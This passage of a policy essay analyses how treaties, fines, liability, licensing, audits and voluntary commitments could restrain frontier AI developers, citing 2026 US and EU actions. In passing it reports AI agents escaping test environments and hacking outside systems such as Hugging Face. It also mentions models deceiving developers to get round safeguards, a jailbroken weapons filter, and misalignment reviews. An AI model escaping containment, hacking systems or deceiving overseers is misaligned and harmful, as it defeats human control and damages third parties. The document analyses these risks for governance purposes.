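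Governments can also pay for restraint. Developing countries feared that the Montreal Protocol would force them to buy expensive substitutes, so in 1990 the richer members agreed to a fund that covers the extra cost of switching. China and India joined the protocol within about two years. The fund has since received billions of dollars. Members also promised not to trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the protocol, so a government that refused the money risked losing suppliers and customers too. The NPT similarly offers civil nuclear technology, and SWP credits American security guarantees with reducing other states' incentive to build their own weapons.

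An agreement without a penalty or a payment may have no effect. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* asked officials and other informed people in four rich countries about a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad. Four years after its adoption, most reported that it had led to no significant change in policy. Payments can fail too. Under a UN carbon-trading scheme, some factories apparently made more of a refrigerant to earn credits for destroying its by-product. A fund that pays countries to stop AI projects could similarly tempt them to start some. Paying only for the verified cost of complying, as the Montreal fund tries to do, is safer.

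The past agreements suggest that a combination of payments and threats works best, though four cases are not many. The largest known violation occurred under the biological weapons convention, which had almost no penalties or payments behind it. The Montreal Protocol had both and did best, with the help of cheap substitutes. For most countries, an AI agreement could copy it fairly directly by offering access to approved models and computing power, and by denying chips to those that refuse. The same offer would give the United States and China little reason to join, since each can build its own systems. In return for joining, each would want proof that the other has stopped.

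## Binding rules and penalties for AI developers

A government has far more power over a company on its own territory than over a rival state. It can search the company's offices, fine it, block its products and prosecute its executives. These powers work well against a developer that expects the regulator to catch it and has enough to lose, but less well when the harm would be more than the developer could pay for.

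### When a fine is large enough to deter

A developer that cares only about money will obey a rule if breaking it costs more, on average, than it earns:

p × F > G

Here p is the probability that a regulator detects and punishes the breach, F is the penalty, and G is what the developer gains from the breach, such as lower testing costs or an earlier release.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the expected fine is €300 million, or about five and a half days of turnover. If the developer could gain €400 million by skipping a round of required safety tests, it would skip them.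 It would run the tests if the chance of detection rose above two thirds, or if the fine rose above 4 percent of turnover. The Commission may also impose less than the maximum, which weakens the deterrent further.

Turnover is a poor basis for fining a company that has raised a lot of money but sells little. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* mentions that the AI company SSI was worth $32 billion. If such a company had a turnover below €500 million, the Commission could fine it at most €15 million, less than a thousandth of its value.

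Daily fines are harder to treat as a fixed cost, because a developer that hides a breach for longer pays more when the regulator finds it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that the US Congress has been considering since July, originally set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Over a year, that comes to as much as $365 million per violation. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, which over a year would be 18 percent of a $20 billion turnover.

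Whistleblowers can raise p, because a company's employees are the most likely to know that it skipped its tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* therefore identifies a weakness in the July bill, which gave employees no way to report a violation.

Competition affects the other side of the inequality, because G includes the value of staying ahead. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI developers can all be better off if everyone holds back, even though each does better by pressing on whatever the others do. A penalty that applies to all of them makes pressing on less attractive and gives each developer some assurance that its rivals will hold back too.

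### Why penalties weaken as the harm grows

A company cannot pay more than it owns. If an AI system caused a disaster that killed a million people, the harm would be valued at $10 trillion, using the $10 million that US agencies place on a life. A developer worth $500 billion could pay only a twentieth of that, even if a court took everything.

This affects which precautions a developer will buy. Say the chance of the disaster is 1 percent and a precaution costing $5 billion would halve it. The precaution is worth $50 billion to society, which is half a percent of $10 trillion. But it saves the developer only half a percent of its own $500 billion, or $2.5 billion, so the developer declines. The precaution would be worth even less to the developer if victims might fail to prove who was responsible.

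If the catastrophe destroys the courts or kills everyone, no penalty can follow. Executives would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful regardless of the law. But an executive who expects a rival to build the same system anyway may think that holding back would do little to keep them safe.

One remedy is to punish the risky act before it causes harm. If a developer releases a model without the required tests, a regulator can see the offence and impose a fine that the developer can afford to pay. To deter this, the fine only has to exceed what the developer gains by skipping the tests. LawAI adds that speed matters as well as irreversibility, since an attack on critical infrastructure may be over before any legal remedy arrives. It also points out that developers, and then their customers, pay for prevention, whereas a system of compensation leaves victims to bear the harm first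 and then sue.

The main objection is that regulators may misjudge which acts are dangerous, so that developers pay for pointless tests and users wait longer for safe products. Checks before release also come too late for a system that escapes during development. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 did so during an internal exercise, so a useful rule would have to cover testing and internal use.

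Compulsory insurance is a second remedy. An insurer has a reason to inspect the developer and charge more for careless work, and it adds its own assets to what victims can recover. But insurers price risks from past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes. An insurer also bears no losses above its policy limit. American nuclear operators must carry insurance, but federal law caps the industry's liability for an accident at roughly $16 billion and leaves any harm beyond that to the public or to Congress. Insurance would work much the same way for AI, giving developers a reason to prevent moderate accidents but only an indirect reason to prevent the worst ones.

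The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a third remedy, in which courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents to account for the catastrophe that might have happened instead. If a system has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 million of ordinary harm and a 0.01 percent chance of causing the $10 trillion disaster, the disaster adds $1 billion of expected harm. Because a lawsuit happens in only one case in a hundred, the court would have to add $100 billion to the ordinary damages to make the developer take that $1 billion into account.

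That award is a thousand times the compensation. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, so American courts would probably refuse it. The method also works only if small accidents come first and have the same causes as large ones. A system that behaves well until it can take control would produce no earlier lawsuits. A smaller award would still be better than none, because developers would treat a near miss as more than a public relations problem.

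### Licences and audits

A rule that requires a licence or other approval before release puts a company's gain from the model at risk, as well as exposing the company to a penalty. Releases are public, so the chance of detecting an unapproved one is close to 1, and a company without approval earns nothing from the model.

Licensing requires the regulator to know whether a model is dangerous before many people have used it. Suppose one model in 50 is dangerous, and the tests catch 80 percent of dangerous models but wrongly flag 10 percent of safe ones. With tests this weak, the regulator would on average block about six safe models for every dangerous one it blocked, and a fifth of the dangerous models would still get through.

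Staffing matters just as much. Under a proposed federal framework that Khan examined, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. But it could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. If the agency could evaluate six models a year and developers released twelve, half would go out unexamined. If the models had to wait instead, the queue would grow by six each year, and the agency's small budget would delay developers. Legislators who want a strong licence have to make models wait for evaluation and pay for enough evaluators to keep the delays tolerable.

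The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that a government that decides whether a company may earn revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety, including restrictions on speech. This danger grows with the regulator's discretion. Published criteria and a quick appeal would reduce it, though they would also slow refusals.

Audits require less of the regulator, which only has to know whether the auditor is competent and honest. The July version of the FRONTIER Act required an annual independent audit of large developers. It also required very large developers to retain a licensed "independent verification organisation" with access to unredacted records at any time. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

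The weak point is the word "retain", because the developer would choose and pay its own auditor. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, suggests how much this matters. Under the usual system, industrial plants hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when they were above it. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors check their work. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and the plants then polluted less. Judging whether a model will deceive people is much harder than measuring smoke, so AI auditors may be more tempted to give developers the results they want.

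The FRONTIER Act's main protection against this was an annual report on auditors' independence by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. The report would reveal a problem after it had developed, whereas random assignment could prevent it. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wants the law to require "truly independent monitors" inside every AI company. Monitors inside a company see much more than annual visitors, but they may come to share its outlook.

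### Standards, disclosure and liability

To set a safety standard, a regulator has to know which precautions work, which is difficult when researchers do not know how to make a highly capable system safe. The July FRONTIER Act left most of the content to developers, who would have to write and follow their own safety frameworks. This gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague, since vague commitments are harder to break. The bill tried to limit this by having a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, set minimum requirements.

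The bill also gave auditors a benchmark that is hard to apply. A developer's precautions were adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The bill counted a risk as catastrophic if a model might materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in certain kinds of incident. That is far below the threshold most writers on existential risk have in mind. A developer that expected its model to cure cancer could argue that the benefits outweighed almost any such risk.

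Rules also go out of date while officials write them. The FRONTIER Act allowed 180 days for its main regulations. Khan cites a worse precedent, a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years later, the government still had not settled what counts as a reportable incident. At the rates of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, the computing power needed for a given capability falls in 18 months by about 5-fold at the low estimate and 465-fold at the high one.

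The July bill set its thresholds badly. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but had no stated power to lower it, so the rules would have covered fewer and fewer of the models that mattered. The bill's heavier duties applied only to "large" developers, which needed gross revenues above $50 million as well as $1 billion of spending on AI. A company with no customers could therefore spend any amount on a dangerous system without an audit.

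Disclosure duties require regulators to know the least in advance, since the developer supplies the facts. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California's law and the EU's code of practice set deadlines based on severity. A short deadline helps only after somebody notices the incident. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the Hugging Face breach, and a 72-hour limit that began at discovery would not have shortened that delay.

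The definition of an incident should not require much harm. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four kinds of incident in the FRONTIER Act required none, including loss of control and a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards. Regulators who hear about such near misses can act before anyone is hurt, if they have the power to. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI considers companies' voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory reporting combined with the ability to investigate serious incidents. Without the right to inspect records, a regulator can't tell whether a company that reports no incidents has actually had none.

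Liability requires the least foresight from regulators, but it demands the most proof from everyone else because a court has to decide who caused the harm. That may be hard if a user modified the model or several agents were involved. Two bills in Congress would make lawsuits easier. The CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, so that people they harm could bring product liability claims under federal law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary. The bill's supporters argue that society otherwise bears the consequences of companies' decisions.

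Scholars disagree about how much to rely on lawsuits. LawAI cites Weil's view that liability is the most suitable tool for regulating AI. It also cites a paper by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that describes liability's limits and argues for more transparency instead. Weil's view is strongest for moderate harms to an identifiable victim, such as Hugging Face, and weakest for catastrophes, because the developer could pay for only a small part of the damage.

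### Europe's new powers

Since August, the Commission has been able to fine developers, evaluate general-purpose models and restrict those models' access to the European market. Losing that market could cost a developer with many European customers more than the maximum fine, and the Commission would not have to wait for a disaster before acting.

The Commission may soon make its first serious use of these powers. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web reported that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

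Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the Act doesn't cover the stage at which a loss of control is likely to begin, because developers usually find out what a system can do before they sell it. The investigations may settle the question, but they will probably take many months. Until then, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of punishment. The 50 percent used in the earlier calculation may be much too high, and developers have little reason to assume otherwise until the Commission wins a case.

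### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The United States acted faster and with less legal basis. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June, soon after the executive order with its voluntary framework, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The department let the company restore them on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called the action a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable, which it describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to block all foreigners without also blocking other users.

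OpenAI was next. It had not planned to restrict its GPT-5.6 model but, at the White House's request, limited access to it to a handful of approved American organisations, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this on 26 June and said such a process should not become the long-term default.

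These events are the best evidence so far that a government can stop a release. The government acted within days, and it took Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days instead of threatening a fine that the company could treat as a business expense. The case is evidence against the claim that regulation is always too slow for AI.

The legal basis was much weaker. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory approval system without a statute, and that the courts would quickly have stopped any attempt. Export control was attractive because Congress had already granted the power and US law exempts most export decisions from the usual public consultation and much of the usual court review. But Congress wrote the export law to keep sensitive goods from foreigners, so it gives the government little help with a model that is dangerous in American hands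 or one that escapes from an American laboratory.

The evidence was also thin. According to the Cato Institute (2026), the government gave verbal evidence for the controls, and no expert-led evaluation was reported. Anthropic claimed it had tested the model with officials and received assurances that it was safe. A former Biden administration adviser called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based" (Politico, quoted in PYMNTS).

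Arbitrary enforcement is unfair and weakens deterrence. A developer compares its chance of being punished if it is careless with its chance if it is careful, so the earlier inequality should use the difference between the two. Suppose the chance of a €600 million loss is 50 percent for a careless developer and 30 percent for a careful one. Care then saves €120 million on average, not €300 million. If the government is equally likely to block either one's model, care saves nothing. When officials cannot explain why they blocked one model and approved another, developers have more reason to seek favor with the White House than to improve their tests.

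Critics with very different politics have reached similar conclusions. Cato, which generally opposes regulation, calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only and says the administration reportedly finalised it in early August without publishing it. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules. In Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators ask the administration to work with Congress on a public framework in statute, so that companies know the rules and the government can "act quickly when genuine risks arise".

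The FRONTIER Act's July text shows what such a compromise might look like. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and for 90 days on a final written finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court. No federal official could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way. This would keep most of the speed seen in June but be much less arbitrary. It would also leave the government without a quick way to stop a model whose danger was serious but not yet imminent.

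### State laws and the proposals in Congress

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for frontier developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers.

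SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns in less than half an hour. The law therefore relies on publicity and on companies' reluctance to break the law. It could still make later rules easier to write by showing what developers promise and how often they break those promises. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

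None of the main federal proposals had become law by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
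| Status, early December 2026 | Introduced in July and since revised | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Main weakness | Much depends on developers' own frameworks | A bad test or slow approval affects every release | Most measures start after 18 months |

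Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would require tests before internal use as well as before release, which addresses the problem of systems that escape during development. CAISI could also require companies to keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow and to maintain meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

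The penalties and limits would have little effect during the 18 months before most of the Act takes effect, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. An advocate who thinks dangerous systems are less than two years away should probably care more about those orders than the rest of the bill. The MONITOR Act would come closest to putting the current informal licensing system into law. That would be an improvement if the approval criteria are public, but it would be a risk if they remain as vague as they were in June.

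Politics has moved quickly on whether federal law should override state AI rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares state laws with a June draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, which would have restricted state regulation for three years. The July FRONTIER Act also overrode state rules on frontier safety, and a supporter quoted by Rep. Jay Obernolte wanted uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. By December, no major frontier bill made that trade. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling".

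Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The new Democratic majorities may be more receptive, but a bill would still normally need the president's signature.

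Developers are also trying to shape the rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording that overrode some state laws. This is evidence of lobbying, but not yet of regulatory capture, in which an agency uses its powers to benefit the industry it supervises. The United States has no dedicated frontier AI regulator to capture. But an agency that depended on developers for its expertise, its test methods and its staff's next jobs would be easy to capture, and exempting small firms from the heaviest duties would not prevent large firms from capturing it.

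### Would developers leave?

Opponents of strict rules often say that developers will go elsewhere. The evidence differs depending on whether they mean that a company will move its headquarters, stop selling in the regulated market, or give up work that foreign rivals then take over.

There is little sign of companies moving. In September 2026, a year after California passed SB 53, Schiff wrote that many AI companies and their workers were in the state. This is weak evidence, because SB 53 costs little to obey. Pollution rules offer somewhat better evidence. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that strict rules can affect where polluting industries put their plants, but the effects are small compared with other influences on trade and investment. A frontier developer would also have to move or replace specialised staff and large data centres.

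Moving its headquarters would not help a developer much if the law applies wherever the product is sold. The EU's AI Act covers any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, so a company can escape the Act only by giving up its European customers. Suppose Europe provides 20 percent of a developer's turnover, and a quarter of that is profit. Leaving would cost the developer 5 percent of its worldwide turnover every year, more than the maximum fine of 3 percent. The developer should stay and comply unless compliance costs more than 5 percent of turnover a year.

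Past behaviour roughly fits this reasoning. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI made changes to satisfy the privacy regulator and returned in about four weeks. In 2024, Meta declined to release some of its openly available models in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. It was giving those models away, so it had less revenue to lose. Companies seem more willing to withhold a product than to move, and most willing to withhold it when it earns little.

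For catastrophic risk, the most serious version of the argument concerns foreign rivals. RANE warns that American restrictions could slow US innovation and help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models. A government that controls access to a large market has some power over those companies too, since it can require foreign models to meet the same standard before they are sold there. But this protects only against dangers from models sold in that market. It wouldn't stop a developer that wants a superintelligence for its own use or its government's, because that developer doesn't need foreign customers.

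## Engagement through commitments, rewards and shared standards

A regulator can punish only what it finds out about, and the people who built a frontier model know the most about it. Engagement tries to persuade them to share what they know and take precautions voluntarily. It is cheap and quick to adopt, so in the worked example it has a 90 percent chance of adoption, but its effectiveness is only 0.1. The effectiveness figure should be higher if developers keep promises that nobody can enforce, and their record since 2023 gives some idea of whether they do.

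### Information, rewards and safe harbours

American aviation has a well-tested way of getting people to admit mistakes. Since 1976, pilots have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names and circulates the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports, most of them presumably about events no inspector would have noticed.

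A government could offer AI developers a similar exchange, with protection from fines for anyone who promptly reports a near miss. Like any safe harbour, this gives developers little reason to report if they face no penalties otherwise. Anonymity would also protect them less than it protects pilots, who number in the hundreds of thousands. If only five companies train frontier models, rivals will probably guess which one had the near miss.

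Developers can also pay outsiders to find faults. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a new filter meant to stop its model Claude from helping with chemical weapons. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels, and one of them found a single method that defeated the filter every time. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total, a very low price for learning about such a flaw before a terrorist does. Such rewards suit faults that outsiders can find and demonstrate. They would help much less with a model that conceals its goals, because even its developer may not know how to recognise one.

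People who test a model without permission may break the developer's terms of service and hacking laws. A developer that offers them a safe harbour risks little more than embarrassment, but this doesn't help with models that the developer uses only internally.

Companies can also work out good practice before legislators know enough to require it. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first company safety framework, a document stating which dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and the next year California's SB 53 required large developers to do so.

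### Professional norms and outside pressure

Seth Baum thinks policy has paid too little attention to what developers want. In *On the Promotion of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2017) distinguishes between extrinsic measures, which impose outside constraints or incentives, and intrinsic ones, which make researchers want to build safe systems. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises the worry that researchers who resent an extrinsic rule will look for ways around it. Baum therefore recommends intrinsic measures, alone or combined with rules.

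Some of the proposed measures use social pressure. Groups of researchers can openly promote safe AI and hold conferences about it, respected people can deliver the message, and researchers in the field can stigmatize careless work. Other measures rely on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's stated beliefs. If a researcher has publicly said that safety matters and is reminded of this after cutting corners, they may resolve the discomfort by coming to care about safety.

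The best-known evidence that outside pressure can weaken motivation comes from Israeli day-care centres. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 that late pickups roughly doubled after six centres began fining parents for them, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Apparently, parents had felt obliged to be on time until the fine made lateness seem like a service they could buy. A small fine on AI developers could have the same effect, and California's maximum fine is small enough for a large developer to treat as a price. The argument also applies to bounties, since rewards are external incentives too.

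But a parent who felt guilty about being late could leave work earlier, whereas a researcher who cares about safety usually doesn't decide when a model is released. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Some of OpenAI's staff evidently had the motivation Baum wants to encourage, but it was not enough to make the executives heed the warnings.

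Norms have sometimes changed what companies do. After thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to develop AI for weapons. No law required this, and the pledge lasted more than six years. Google dropped it in February 2025, in an announcement that referred to global competition for AI leadership.

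Baum also claims, more convincingly, that intrinsic factors can determine whether extrinsic measures succeed. A whistleblower rule, for instance, achieves nothing if employees think safety tests are a waste of time. The claim that rules destroy motivation has much less support where the penalty is large and falls on a company, because a company is unlikely to treat a penalty such as losing access to the European market as a fee.

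### The White House commitments of 2023

The most detailed test so far of voluntary promises concerns eight commitments that companies made to the White House under President Biden. They covered adversarial testing, information sharing, model weight security, rewards for outsiders who report faults, marking AI-generated content, public reporting, research on societal risks, and using AI on major social problems. Fifteen companies signed in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

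Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They gave a company one point for an indicator if its own publications showed that it had kept that promise, and zero otherwise. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using documents published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

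| Share of indicators satisfied | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The mean score was 52 percent. On the security of model weights, Wang and colleagues found an average of 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero. The average score for rewarding outside reports was 34 percent. Wang and colleagues link that result to earlier research showing that companies' policies discourage independent testing, partly because researchers without a safe harbour fear legal action.

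These figures measure what companies disclosed, so a company failed an indicator if it published nothing about it. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. One of the five indicators OpenAI missed was a programme to detect threats from insiders, and OpenAI may well have had one but preferred not to reveal the details to potential thieves. The 17 percent figure is therefore poor evidence that the weights were easy to steal, though it does show that the public could not check whether they were.

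Some of the high scores are equally uninformative. Content marking averaged 92 percent, but several companies scored 100 percent because they made no systems that generate pictures or sound. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would have wanted to do anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues had no measure of what the companies would have done without the commitments, so the 52 percent is neither a compliance rate nor an estimate of the commitments' effect.

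The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Membership may have helped them, since the forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. But it is at least as likely that the companies that joined were already inclined to be careful, or to write about being careful. The evidence on the nuclear treaty has the same selection problem.

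Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state exactly what counts as meeting them, fit the business of each company that signs, and let the public verify compliance. In September 2026 six companies signed a new set of commitments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls on model capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

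The outside auditor is an improvement on the 2023 promises. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, so customers and legislators may learn no more than they did from those promises. If only the board knows about a failure, it can't hurt the company's reputation, and the company has less reason to prevent the next one.

### How companies have revised their safety frameworks

A safety framework contains more specific promises than either White House document, but the company that wrote it can change it. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The next month, shortly before releasing the first model covered by its security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that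 it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind, by contrast, expanded its framework that September to cover models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

Anthropic made a larger change with version 3 of its framework. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list of complaints by the safety advocate Nathan Calvin, including that this version abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Sanders and Casar wanted their ban to enforce this kind of promise. Anthropic weakened its own promise before their bill appeared or soon after, and this did not require a rival to break one first.

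Amodei replied that the changes were necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", is to show that a company can build AI responsibly and so raise the standard for the whole industry. He believes this works much better for a company at the frontier. He lists several costly decisions as evidence of good faith, including strict biological safeguards, a delay to the Mythos model and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies.

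These sacrifices count against the cynical view that voluntary precautions are only publicity. But a developer that must stay at the frontier to have influence cannot stop for long while its rivals continue, so the strategy can justify only limited caution. The developer's promises are most reliable when it can keep them without falling behind the frontier.

### The EU Code of Practice

Europe has tied voluntary standards to a law. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, written by independent experts. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show this in some other way.

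The first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

xAI signed only part of the code, but that part includes the chapter that matters for preventing catastrophes. Meta's refusal to sign did much less damage than it would have done to a purely voluntary scheme, because the law still covers Meta's models in Europe. The code shows how engagement can fill in the details of a binding rule. The companies that know most about testing help define adequate practice. But they may define it to suit themselves, and a regulator without enough expertise may not notice.

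### Access to models before release

The American framework of June 2026 addresses the shortage of information more directly. The executive order gave agencies 60 days to set up a process through which developers can let the government access their most capable models before release. The process includes classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Access lasts up to 30 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days, but the administration shortened the period after the industry objected.

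Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had voluntarily submitted models to CAISI for testing before the order. The order makes this testing more regular and gives the security agencies a larger role in it. An evaluator at the NSA may know things about foreign hacking groups that no company does, so the exchange could help both sides.

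The order states that the framework is not a licensing requirement. But in practice the government had a great deal of leverage, because it had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models ten days after the president signed the order. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 in July, and that Google gave them early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model that month. Both companies cooperated under the threat of similar action, so these cases are not clear evidence that engagement works without coercion.

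The administration reviewed a draft with companies on 4 August but declined to publish it, and The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release details. Some technical secrecy is reasonable, because published tests for weapons knowledge could help people who would misuse them and let developers train their models to pass. But keeping the whole framework secret prevents outsiders from knowing which models qualify, who takes part or whether a model did badly, so customers and investors cannot reward a developer for cooperating. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, also reports critics' complaint that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

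Like other checks before release, the process also comes too late for a system that escapes during development.

### What a consenting company lets outsiders see

Independent evaluators can sometimes examine a company's internal workings much earlier. METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own systems. In October 2026 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

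The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples the company had withheld from the public version.

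This is more than a company would probably write about itself. It is also a warning, since a risk that is low because models are weak will rise as they improve.

The review had severe limits. Jurkovic and colleagues described their work as relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. They could judge whether the argument followed from the evidence Anthropic presented, but had little means of checking whether that evidence was complete. Anthropic could also have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication, though it did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback.

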